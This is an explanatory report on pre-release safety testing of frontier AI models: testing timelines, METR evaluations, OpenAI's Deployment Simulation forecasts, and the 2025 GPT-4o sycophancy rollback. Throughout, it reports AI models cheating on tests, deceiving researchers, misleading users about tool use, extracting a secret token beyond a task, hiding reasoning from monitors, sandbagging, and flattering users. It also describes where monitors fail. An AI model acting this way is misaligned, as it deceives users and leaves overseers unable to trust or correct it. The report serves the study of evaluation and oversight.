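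Long tasks add to the work of testing. METR gave the model two software projects, including a program that tells people when and where to stargaze. METR estimated that each would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours. People had to judge the results. The model and an earlier checkpoint together made five attempts at each project, and all ten failed. Five attempts at a project are not many, because a model that succeeded one time in six would still fail all five about 40% of the time.

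Evaluators also have to read what the model did, because it may have passed a test by cheating. An automated monitor flagged 27 of 385 attempts as possible reward hacking, and METR's staff confirmed 14 after reading them. Counting those 14 as failures cut the estimated horizon by about an hour. When staff examined failed attempts, they found seven faulty or unclear tasks, and excluding those tasks raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes.

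Meanwhile, the model was changing. METR received one checkpoint on 4 November and another on 7 November, and learned on 11 November that the later one was final. The next day it learned that a bug might have affected its results and that it should ideally rerun the tests. It sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November. Longer access would have made this rush less likely, but Charnock and colleagues point out that it also gives a company more time to change the model, so the version evaluators test may differ more from the one users get.

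More time would not have solved every problem METR met in June 2026, when METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. This model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same kind of harness. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
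|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40 hours) |
| Leave them out | 71 hours (95% interval 13 to 11,400 hours) |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

METR regarded none of these as a robust measurement. It relied instead on other test scores from OpenAI and the general trend in AI progress to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. Part of the remedy is for evaluators to use the time between releases to prepare longer tasks that are harder to cheat on.

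### How much time evaluators have had

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* relays testers' accounts that they had up to six months to test GPT-4. One person familiar with the work said that testers discovered dangerous abilities only after two months. For the newer o3 model, some testers expected to have less than a week, and a person who knew about its testing called the haste "reckless". Windows Central also cites a 2024 report that OpenAI sent invitations to the GPT-4o launch party before its safety team had tested the model.

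The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* also reports that OpenAI had promised to check whether someone could make a model more dangerous by training it further, for instance on biology. According to the *Financial Times*, it had done this only with older, weaker models. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient, and Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also defended testing checkpoints saved before training had finished, saying they were nearly identical to the final models.

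The evaluators' own reports allow a partial check. The blogger miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, used an AI model to collect the published periods and checked some of them by hand. These are the main ones since 2024:

| Model | Released | Outside evaluator | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
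| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI's figure) or three weeks (METR's) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
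| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation | 8 days |

The *Financial Times* was right that testing had become much shorter than for GPT-4, for which OpenAI began recruiting outside experts about seven months before release. But testing periods haven't shortened steadily since. METR had six days for o1-preview and three weeks for GPT-5 a year later. It also had at least 15 days for o3, so the testers who had less than a week must have been a different group. Many companies and evaluators don't publish their testing periods, and the published ones may not be typical.

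Almost all of these testing periods fall short of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Under the code, published in July 2025, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations of severe risks. GPT-5 comes closest, because METR received its first checkpoint exactly 20 working days before the release. The UK institute had three days with Claude Opus 4.6, which is 15% of the 20 days.

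Claude Opus 4.6 is the clearest example of a deadline limiting what a test could cover. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received its first checkpoint 12 days before the launch. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment because developing the experiments it needed would have taken too long, and Anthropic released the model on schedule.

A company could give each model four weeks of outside testing and still release models often. Anthropic's recent Opus models came out 57 days apart on average, which leaves room for a 28-day test if the company trains the next model in the meantime. But four weeks of testing would rule out a loop as fast as Cursor's.

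Safety documents have sometimes lagged behind releases as well. OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, but its system card (the company's safety report on the model) describes outside testing that continued until late June, so the card can't have been complete until at least six weeks after the launch. *Lab Behavior & Industry*, an unsigned wiki page, lists GPT-4.1 (2025) as having no technical safety report. In 2026, outside researchers complained that the system card for GPT-5.4 didn't cover the Pro version.

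The two periods from 2026 suggest that short outside tests continued at least until April. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports more generally that outside evaluators have rarely had access to a model more than a few weeks before launch. The change in the summer was to OpenAI's own testing.

### OpenAI slows down and shelves a model

凤凰网's *AI越强，OpenAI和Anthropic为什么反而想踩刹车？* (2026), a Chinese news report, reported that OpenAI shut down part of its training infrastructure on 20 July 2026 after discovering that AI agents had broken through the defences of its research systems. OpenAI later reopened the infrastructure with more restrictions. According to the report, it also paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for about two weeks, and on 7 August it confined GPT-6 Astra to a more secure environment because early tests suggested that the model might have critical hacking abilities.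 Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported the same day that OpenAI would expand its safety tests.

GPT-6 Astra reached its first outside users 27 days later. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the pause and the extra safety work had delayed the release by "a certain number of weeks". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a new evaluation of alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developers and users intend and stays within the limits they set. A model that fails this evaluation can't be used, even inside the company.

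OpenAI had planned to release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but on 28 September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the company had shelved it. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. In *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, Gangwar (2026) summarises the reported faults: the model didn't follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks. In November, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

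OpenAI gave up a model because of its behaviour, even though it expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. It had promised in May 2025 to treat a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch. This is the strongest evidence against the claim that a deadline always turns testing into a formality. The case also supports testing first, since the tests found faults that could have done real damage in customers' systems.

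The delay was fairly short, though: OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, about a month after the planned date for the shelved model. OpenAI also set the standard and judged the result, so outsiders can't tell how bad a model has to be to fail. Even METR's published evaluations are only partly independent. Its confidentiality agreement gave OpenAI the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on private information, although METR says OpenAI's review didn't alter its conclusions.

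### What tests miss and models can hide

People who want to test first can agree with supporters of early release that tests can't reveal everything that use will, and still prefer to find the remaining faults with a few closely monitored users. METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol gives them some support. Before general release, OpenAI monitored the model inside the company and found incidents of misbehaviour, which METR took as a sign that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies.

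But METR also found that if later models misbehave less, no ordinary test before release could show whether they are better behaved or have learned to evade the monitors. To tell the difference, evaluators need deep access to the company's internal systems.

In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) propose giving outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees and letting them work continuously. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors AI agents inside Anthropic and found several previously unknown weaknesses. Amodei and Altman have both since promised to host evaluators in this way. This would be a large improvement on a few days of remote access, but continuous testing never finishes, so someone still has to decide when the evidence is good enough to launch.

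Models may also detect that they are being tested and behave better than usual, or hide what they can do. METR expected GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to detect its tests fairly easily. It checked 81 records of the model's written reasoning and found no sign of deliberate underperformance. It also relied on OpenAI's assurance that training had not directly pushed the model to hide misaligned reasoning.

Reading a model's reasoning is becoming a less reliable check. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write down incriminating thoughts, and that it can underperform without detection when researchers tell it to. Good test results are therefore weaker evidence than they used to be, but bad ones are still informative. A model that deceives its testers when it may know they are watching is unlikely to be more honest elsewhere. A bad result was enough for OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1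 Astra.

### The fear of falling behind

A company that waits may also let a less careful rival take the lead. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework letting it adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. It means that a release by the least careful developer can lead others to lower their standards.

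AI companies were under real pressure to release models quickly in 2026. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, four days after OpenAI shut down part of its training infrastructure. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic considered its safeguards strong enough that it did not need to slow down. OpenAI announced days later that it was pausing some of its work. Both companies were preparing for public share sales, which made delays more costly.

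Still, pausing one model doesn't stop the rest of a company's work. According to 凤凰网, models of GPT-6 Astra's class received 59.2% less computing power in the week after OpenAI restricted it, but increases for other models offset about 85% of the reduction. The pause also didn't isolate OpenAI for long. By September, Amodei was also calling for slower improvement in AI abilities, and Altman agreed that companies should control the pace.

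People who want testing finished first reply that competition is a reason for common rules. If every leading developer has to pass the same tests, none falls behind by waiting for the results. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told the *Financial Times* that competition leads companies to cut corners on safety. In a September 2026 policy statement, OpenAI backed international standards for deciding when development should slow or stop.

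Companies that try to agree on such rules may break competition law, because regulators could treat a joint delay as collusion. Amodei has suggested a narrow legal exemption for discussions of AI safety. Compulsory tests would avoid this problem, but Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to lock in its own dominance. A threshold based on computing power would partly address that criticism by exempting small developers, but it would still cover companies trying to catch up with the leaders.

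American rules also wouldn't bind developers elsewhere, including the Chinese companies that release their own flagship models. Amodei accepts that cooperation with China has limits, and suggests starting with narrow and obvious dangers, such as the use of AI to make biological weapons.

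## The case for tests that keep pace with releases

A third view, besides releasing early or testing first, is that companies should fix the tests. Supporters of the other two views tend to assume that good tests are slow and miss a lot. Engineers build most safety tests by hand around faults they already know about, and models can often detect when they are being tested. A better test would run automatically on every new version, use realistic conversations and produce predictions that the company could check after release. It would reveal many faults before users encountered them.

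OpenAI has published a detailed attempt at such a test, Deployment Simulation, which replays past ChatGPT conversations with an unreleased model and counts how often the model misbehaves. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), this saves work because staff running a conventional test have to write or select new prompts for each kind of misbehaviour. Deployment Simulation takes one large effort to build, after which OpenAI can reuse its grading instructions and cover more situations by spending more on computing. The paper gives no figure for how long a run takes.

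### From old conversations to a forecast

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), describe five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Use an automated audit to search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
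4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the grading instructions for each kind, and count how often each one occurs. That rate is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same instructions to real conversations with the new model, and compare the real rates with the forecasts.

Suppose someone asked the current model three questions about a tax form. The new model receives all three questions and the current model's first two answers, then writes its own answer to the third.

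The fifth step is the main difference from an ordinary test. If a company forecasts 20 unsafe replies in every 100,000, it can check that figure after release and, if it was wrong, find out why. It can't check a score of 93% safe answers on a set of difficult prompts this way, because the score doesn't predict how often users will get an unsafe answer.

### How good the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. They removed identifying details and included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out business accounts, developers' traffic, coding sessions and chats with attached files, so the results apply mainly to ordinary chat.

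A grading model looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved harmful content, such as hate or encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine were mostly forms of deception, such as inventing the output of a tool.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts before release, then improved the simulation and registered new ones on 20 April 2026, when the model was already in use. Nobody on the team looked at the real rates until the next day, so the final forecasts were still blind to the outcome.

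The simplest prediction is whether a kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared their method, Deployment Simulation, with OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts from past conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, Deployment Simulation predicted the direction correctly 12 times and the difficult prompts 7 times. Three of the cases the difficult prompts got wrong concerned extremism, where every model involved had a perfect score and the test therefore predicted no change. Without those three cases, Deployment Simulation was right 9 times out of 10 and the difficult prompts 7. For the 14 smaller changes, Deployment Simulation was right 8 times and the difficult prompts 9 times.

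The forecast rates also had a correlation of 0.91 with the real ones on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easy to get here because some faults are always much more common than others. Across the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, the forecasts have a correlation of 0.88 with the real rates, while reusing GPT-5.2's rates gives 0.87.

Williams and colleagues tested that simple alternative directly. If the grader found a fault in K of N real replies, a forecast rate of p scored

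−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

A lower score is better because it means the forecast gave a higher probability to the observed number of faults. In 11 of the 20 categories, Deployment Simulation scored better than the assumption that nothing would change, but its average score was slightly worse. The p-value was 0.66, meaning that if the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable to Deployment Simulation would occur about two-thirds of the time.

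The method had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 more stable ones. A company deciding whether to launch a model doesn't know in advance which categories will change. The forecast for GPT-5.4 differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of at least 1.5 in eight categories, and the real rate then moved in the predicted direction in five of those eight.

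Some of the successes and failures were large (all rates are per 100,000 replies):

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Stating facts it has reason to think false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
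| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast that lying about tools would triple was correct and would have been valuable before launch. But the forecast for false statements predicted a large improvement, and the problem got worse.

The team also published its own mistakes. It had miscalculated the rates that the difficult prompts implied, which made Deployment Simulation look better by comparison. Correcting the calculation after seeing the outcomes weakened the evidence for its advantage over those prompts, from p = 0.006 to p = 0.047. Williams and colleagues no longer describe that result as confirmed. Readers can see these corrections because the team had publicly registered its predictions and scoring rules.

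### Calculator hacking

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. A training bug had rewarded the model for superficial use of its web tools, so it learned to do sums with the browser tool and then behave as if it had searched the web. The arithmetic may be correct, but the model misleads the user about where the answer came from.

Williams and colleagues found this fault, which was new to GPT-5.1, by replaying older conversations through the model and auditing its responses automatically. OpenAI could have done the same before release. This is the best evidence that old conversations can expose new misbehaviour, although it is a single case and the fault was fairly common.

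The method then badly underestimated the same fault. It forecast that calculator hacking would almost disappear in GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 21 times the forecast and three times GPT-5.2's rate. In July OpenAI replayed conversations with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw no calculator hacking. OpenAI had improved the simulation by then, but the earlier error is a reason to check that result against real use.

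### Why the forecasts went wrong

A forecast can miss because people ask the new model different things, or because the simulation doesn't match the real product. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 after its release. Call the original forecast F, the rate in this second simulation S, and the real rate R. Then

F / R = (F / S) × (S / R)

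F/S measures the effect of using GPT-5.2's conversations instead of GPT-5.4's. S/R measures the mismatch between the simulation and the product, because both use the same model and conversations.

The mismatch between the simulation and the product caused most of the largest errors. Without it, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. This is encouraging because engineers can make a simulation more realistic, but they can't control what people will ask. Williams and colleagues suspect the mismatch arose mainly because they generated the simulated replies with different software than ChatGPT uses, a problem they have since corrected. By July, the typical mismatch was a factor of 1.2 for prohibited content and 1.5 for deception and similar behaviour.

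They also found that misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. OpenAI changed its instructions to the models during those periods, which may explain some of the variation. Using only the most recent conversations would probably help.

### Models that recognise a test

Models' awareness of being tested has already influenced alignment test results, as Schoen and Nitishinskaya write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026). This awareness can grow during training. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a researcher reported that it rose from 2% to 20.6% between early and late checkpoints of one training run.

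Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read whole conversations and judge whether each came from a test or from real use. It correctly identified 98.9% to 100% of the examples in each group of conventional tests, because they had exam-style questions and other obvious features of the format. It labelled only 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, close to the 5.4% of real conversations that it mislabelled. In many of the mislabelled conversations, people were trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

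The team also searched the model's written reasoning for thoughts about how someone would grade or monitor it, which researchers call metagaming. Such thoughts appeared in 0.08% of simulated conversations, 0.12% of real ones, and 62% to 76% of examples in two groups of alignment tests. But in this experiment GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations it had begun itself. A new model has to continue conversations its predecessor began, and might notice that the earlier replies are not in its own style.

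### Replaying the work of coding agents

A coding agent's work is much harder to replay than a chat, because the agent may issue hundreds of commands whose results depend on files and online services that have since changed. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. OpenAI instead uses another language model to simulate the result of each command.

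This simulator can consult the original session and a database of past commands and results, run some commands in a copy of the code from the time, and use read-only access to online services. Williams and colleagues tested it on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A judge model saw a real and a simulated ending to each session and had to pick the real one. The judge chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of the extra information, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it. Guessing would give 50%.

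OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives the method's best result for agents so far. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without permission or disabling monitoring, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI found an increase of similar size when it monitored real work inside the company. But some of the replayed sessions came from employees using a near-final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so some internal use came before the forecast.

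For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for GPT-6 Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol, a difference too large to attribute to chance. In one of the 34 cases, an employee had asked GPT-6 Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and the model extracted a secret access token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

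Those counts may overstate the improvement. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. In tasks where neither model showed such awareness, GPT-6 Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags, so openly stated awareness doesn't explain the gap. But the monitor relies on written reasoning, and GPT-6 Astra's reveals less, so the monitor may have missed more of that model's misbehaviour.

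OpenAI plays down the 9.6% figure because several models produced the original sessions. It prefers the realism test, in which simulated endings fooled the judge 42.6% of the time. But that test measures what a judge can detect, and GPT-6 Astra may suspect a simulation for other reasons. The replay still aroused much less suspicion than hand-built tests. When Apollo Research tested GPT-6 Astra for deception, the model mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest.

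The monitor is also weaker on unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. In a test reported in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), researchers removed the description of one known kind at a time from the monitor's instructions, then had it grade serious examples of that kind. It gave 95% of them at least a moderate rating but rated fewer than half as serious. Human reviewers mainly looked at the cases it rated serious, so they could have missed a dangerous new behaviour that the monitor had rated only moderate.

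### Forecasts in routine releases

OpenAI called the method experimental in April 2026 and warned of "sometimes significant biases" in its estimates. By July, it was confident enough in the method to publish forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol. It predicted that prohibited sexual content would rise by about 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and that unacceptable responses about mental health would fall by about 40%. OpenAI decided that the model still met its safety standard and released it, but didn't state what rate would have stopped the launch.

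These forecasts compared a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one. Errors that affect both simulations equally cancel out, so the predicted change should be more reliable than one measured against the old model's real rate.

Checking forecasts after release has proved harder to sustain. In the same July document, OpenAI said it couldn't fairly compare its GPT-5.5 forecasts with real use because it had since changed the simulation too much. It promised to make such checks a priority. The card for GPT-6 Astra then included a forecast for internal coding work but none for ChatGPT conversations. A company that keeps improving its simulation could save the version behind each forecast and use it for the comparison.

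The check also takes time. For GPT-5.4, the team measured real use from 7 to 21 days after release. That schedule suits OpenAI's main models, which come out weeks apart. At its five-hour pace, Cursor would have replaced its model more than 30 times before the measurements began. It could still use a replay as a quick test before each release, but it would have to check the forecasts over many versions together.

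### Replays outside OpenAI

Outside researchers can't use OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its contributors agreed to have their conversations published in return for free access. Forecasts based on 100,000 of these conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models behaved better 63.9% of the time, which is well above chance but too unreliable to decide a launch.

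Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that WildChat also exposed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, at a rate similar to its real-world rate. WildChat worked poorly for faults linked to tools and long tasks, where the errors were about 37 times larger than for other faults. About two-thirds of the conversations in their sample had at most two user messages, and 3% were just a single greeting.

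Sheahan and Carroll then used 10,000 WildChat conversations to rank 15 models from four companies. Eleven of these models also appeared in a ranking by Petri, Anthropic's automated tool for finding misaligned behaviour, and the two rankings put 53 of 55 pairs in the same order. This close agreement is surprising because Petri uses invented scenarios about serious dangers, while WildChat consists of ordinary chats. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that ordinary chats may reveal something about a model's general safety, or that common, minor faults may largely determine Petri's scores too. The judge was an OpenAI model, which may have favoured other OpenAI models.

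This is a step towards outside checks, but it isn't an independent replication, because OpenAI researchers ran both studies. To repeat the main test, another AI company would have to replay its own conversations and publish how its forecasts turned out. Sheahan and Carroll want companies to compare public collections with their private data, so that outsiders know how far they can trust the public versions.

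*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a related method, "mock replay", in which a new model works through a past investigation using the recorded results of every tool call. Before an upgrade, a company could replay 50 saved investigations and see how often the new model reached the same conclusion. Recorded results are exact and free to reuse, but they stop being useful once the new model tries a different command. OpenAI's simulator can generate a result for the new command, but that result may be wrong.

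Igor Ivanov instead made artificial tests more realistic. He reports that his tests for scheming, called LURE, are indistinguishable from real conversations. Such tests could present dangerous situations that a replay of typical conversations would rarely include.

### What a replay leaves out

OpenAI says Deployment Simulation can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A model could help someone plan a mass killing far less often than that and still be too dangerous to release. The method also measures what a model tends to do in ordinary conversations, whereas someone planning an attack will try many ways to get the most out of the model. OpenAI therefore continues to use red teaming and tests of specific dangers. Companies may eventually extend the method to rarer faults by replaying more of the riskiest conversations and correcting the estimates for the unrepresentative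 sample.

Tests built from past conversations can also miss problems with new abilities, because people may give a more capable model tasks that they never tried with the old one. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show the method would still work after a sudden jump in what models can do. OpenAI's long-running model, for instance, failed in ways that the company's existing tests had missed. The method also needs many recent conversations, which a new company, or an established one launching a new kind of product, doesn't have.

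Finally, each replay covers only one reply. It leaves out how the user would have responded, so it can't show a conversation gradually going wrong. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in early experiments and saw no meaningful improvement in their estimates. But the grader still checked only a single reply for faults, and some harms build up over months. For example, warm replies to a lonely person may become harmful only as part of a daily habit. The 20 categories include encouraging emotional dependence but not flattery, the fault that led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in 2025.

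## Does users' approval show that a model is good for them?

A company can use its users' approval as a reward signal in training and again in the A/B test that helps it decide whether to launch. If users like something that is bad for them, both steps make the same error, so the test can't catch what the training introduced. OpenAI had this problem in April 2025 with a version of GPT-4o so flattering that the company withdrew it within days. Experiments since then, along with user data from Anthropic and Meta, suggest that approval is a good guide to faults people can see, but a poor guide to faults that please them or that they have no way to check.

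### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, better memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Memory also made the sycophancy worse in some cases, although the company had no evidence that it did so broadly.

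Adding a fairly small new signal can make training reward flattery over honesty. In an invented example, the primary signal scores an honest reply at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.7, while the new thumbs signal scores them at 0.4 and 0.8. If the thumbs signal has weight w, the honest reply earns 0.8 + 0.4w in total and the flattering one earns 0.7 + 0.8w. The flattering reply therefore has the higher total when w is above 0.25, even though its primary score is lower. OpenAI hasn't published its real weights.

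The offline evaluations, including those of behaviour, looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. OpenAI researchers were studying emotional reliance and models that mirror their users, but that work had not yet produced a release test. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. The company chose to rely on the favourable numbers rather than a few testers' impressions.

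OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, and on Monday 28 April it began rolling back the release. Besides flattering users, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

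### The version called HH

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reconstructed these events in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers had built many candidates for the update and kept the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. In the A/B test, users preferred the replies of a version known internally as HH and, according to four employees, were more likely to come back to it daily. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH and objected that it was too quick to prolong conversations and praised people extravagantly.

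OpenAI's account differs from the *Times*'s. The company wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the *Times* that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. Both statements could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review. OpenAI also didn't mention daily return visits as a point in HH's favour. This omission matters because a chatbot that encourages people to keep talking may well bring them back whether or not the conversations help them. OpenAI attributed the problem to a combination of changes, while the *Times* reported one cause, too much weight on conversations that users had liked.

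The two accounts also describe the rollback differently. OpenAI said it had restored an earlier version with more balanced responses. That version, GG, dated from late March, and the *Times* counts it among the recent updates that Altman admitted were too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG to preserve its gains in mathematics, science and coding. The rollback therefore removed the most flattering version but left hundreds of millions of people with one that was still sycophantic, though less so.

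The *Times* found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. HH was in use for only a few days, so it can't explain a pattern that lasted through the spring and summer. How far ChatGPT caused these crises is disputed. OpenAI and others say some of the people might have become ill anyway.

OpenAI had also been training on users' preferences for longer than its post-mortem suggests. Low (2025), in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, reprinted a *Wall Street Journal* report on the method, which OpenAI internally called LUPO, or "local user preference optimization". ChatGPT showed people pairs of replies millions of times a day, and OpenAI turned their choices into training data. Versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on this data before the model's first release in 2024 improved little on tests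 of science and reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors compare two models' answers. One person who worked on GPT-4o called the effect on daily use a "'wow' bump". Some employees warned that relying too much on this data could make the model unsafe.

### What became of the promises

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement after the rollback, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". In its longer post-mortem, it promised to add a test for sycophancy, as well as the alpha phase and the behaviour checks that could block a launch.

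OpenAI soon introduced its sycophancy test and reported scores in the GPT-5 system card in August 2025, three years after Anthropic had developed its own test. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest sign that a model's behaviour can now block a launch, though flattery was not among the reported reasons. The limited previews of 2026 only partly resemble the promised alpha phase.

The record on the promise about long-term satisfaction is more mixed. OpenAI says it adjusted its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence. GPT-5 was less validating than GPT-4o and pushed back against delusional thinking, but many people found it cold, and Altman restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that a linked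 memo included a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

On 1 December Altman declared a "code red". According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025), he called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and for delays to other work, including AI agents and advertising. In the memo, according to the *Journal* report that Low reprinted, he asked for "better use of user signals" so that OpenAI would top rankings like LM Arena. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company balances user feedback with expert review, safety systems and extensive testing.

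OpenAI could keep its promise and still train on user signals if it limited their weight. But daily active users and LM Arena rankings measure what people like in the moment, and neither would show whether people later regretted relying on a model. OpenAI's October 2026 change to GPT-6 showed that flattery persisted.

### Why optimising a proxy fails

A thumbs-up is an easily measured proxy for whether a reply is good for the user, which is hard to measure. It works reasonably well among ordinary replies, because people tend to prefer correct and useful answers. But training favors whatever scores highest. At first, the easiest way to score higher is to make fewer mistakes. Once the model has fixed most of the mistakes that users notice, it may raise its score more by praising users.

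Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They needed a "true" judgement that they could consult as often as they liked, so they used a large reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models to imitate its ratings, and then trained language models to score well with the smaller ones. As training continued, true quality rose for a while and then fell, even as the proxy score went on rising. For reinforcement learning, the curve was close to

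true quality = d(a − b log d)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities for different replies have moved from those of the starting model. Quality is relative to the starting model, which scores zero. A larger a means that quality rises faster at first, and a larger b means that the proxy's errors do damage sooner. With a = 1, b = 0.5 and natural logarithms, the curve gives:

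| d | Divergence (d²) | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.31 |
| 2.7 | 7.4 | 1.36 (the peak) |
| 4 | 16 | 1.23 |
| 6 | 36 | 0.62 |
| 7.4 | 55 | 0 |
| 8 | 64 | −0.32 |

Quality peaks where log d = a/b − 1. With a better proxy, the peak is higher and comes at a larger d. For example, if b is 0.4 instead of 0.5, quality peaks at 1.79, where d = 4.5. But for any positive a and b, a model trained to about 2.7 times the best value of d is no better than when it started.

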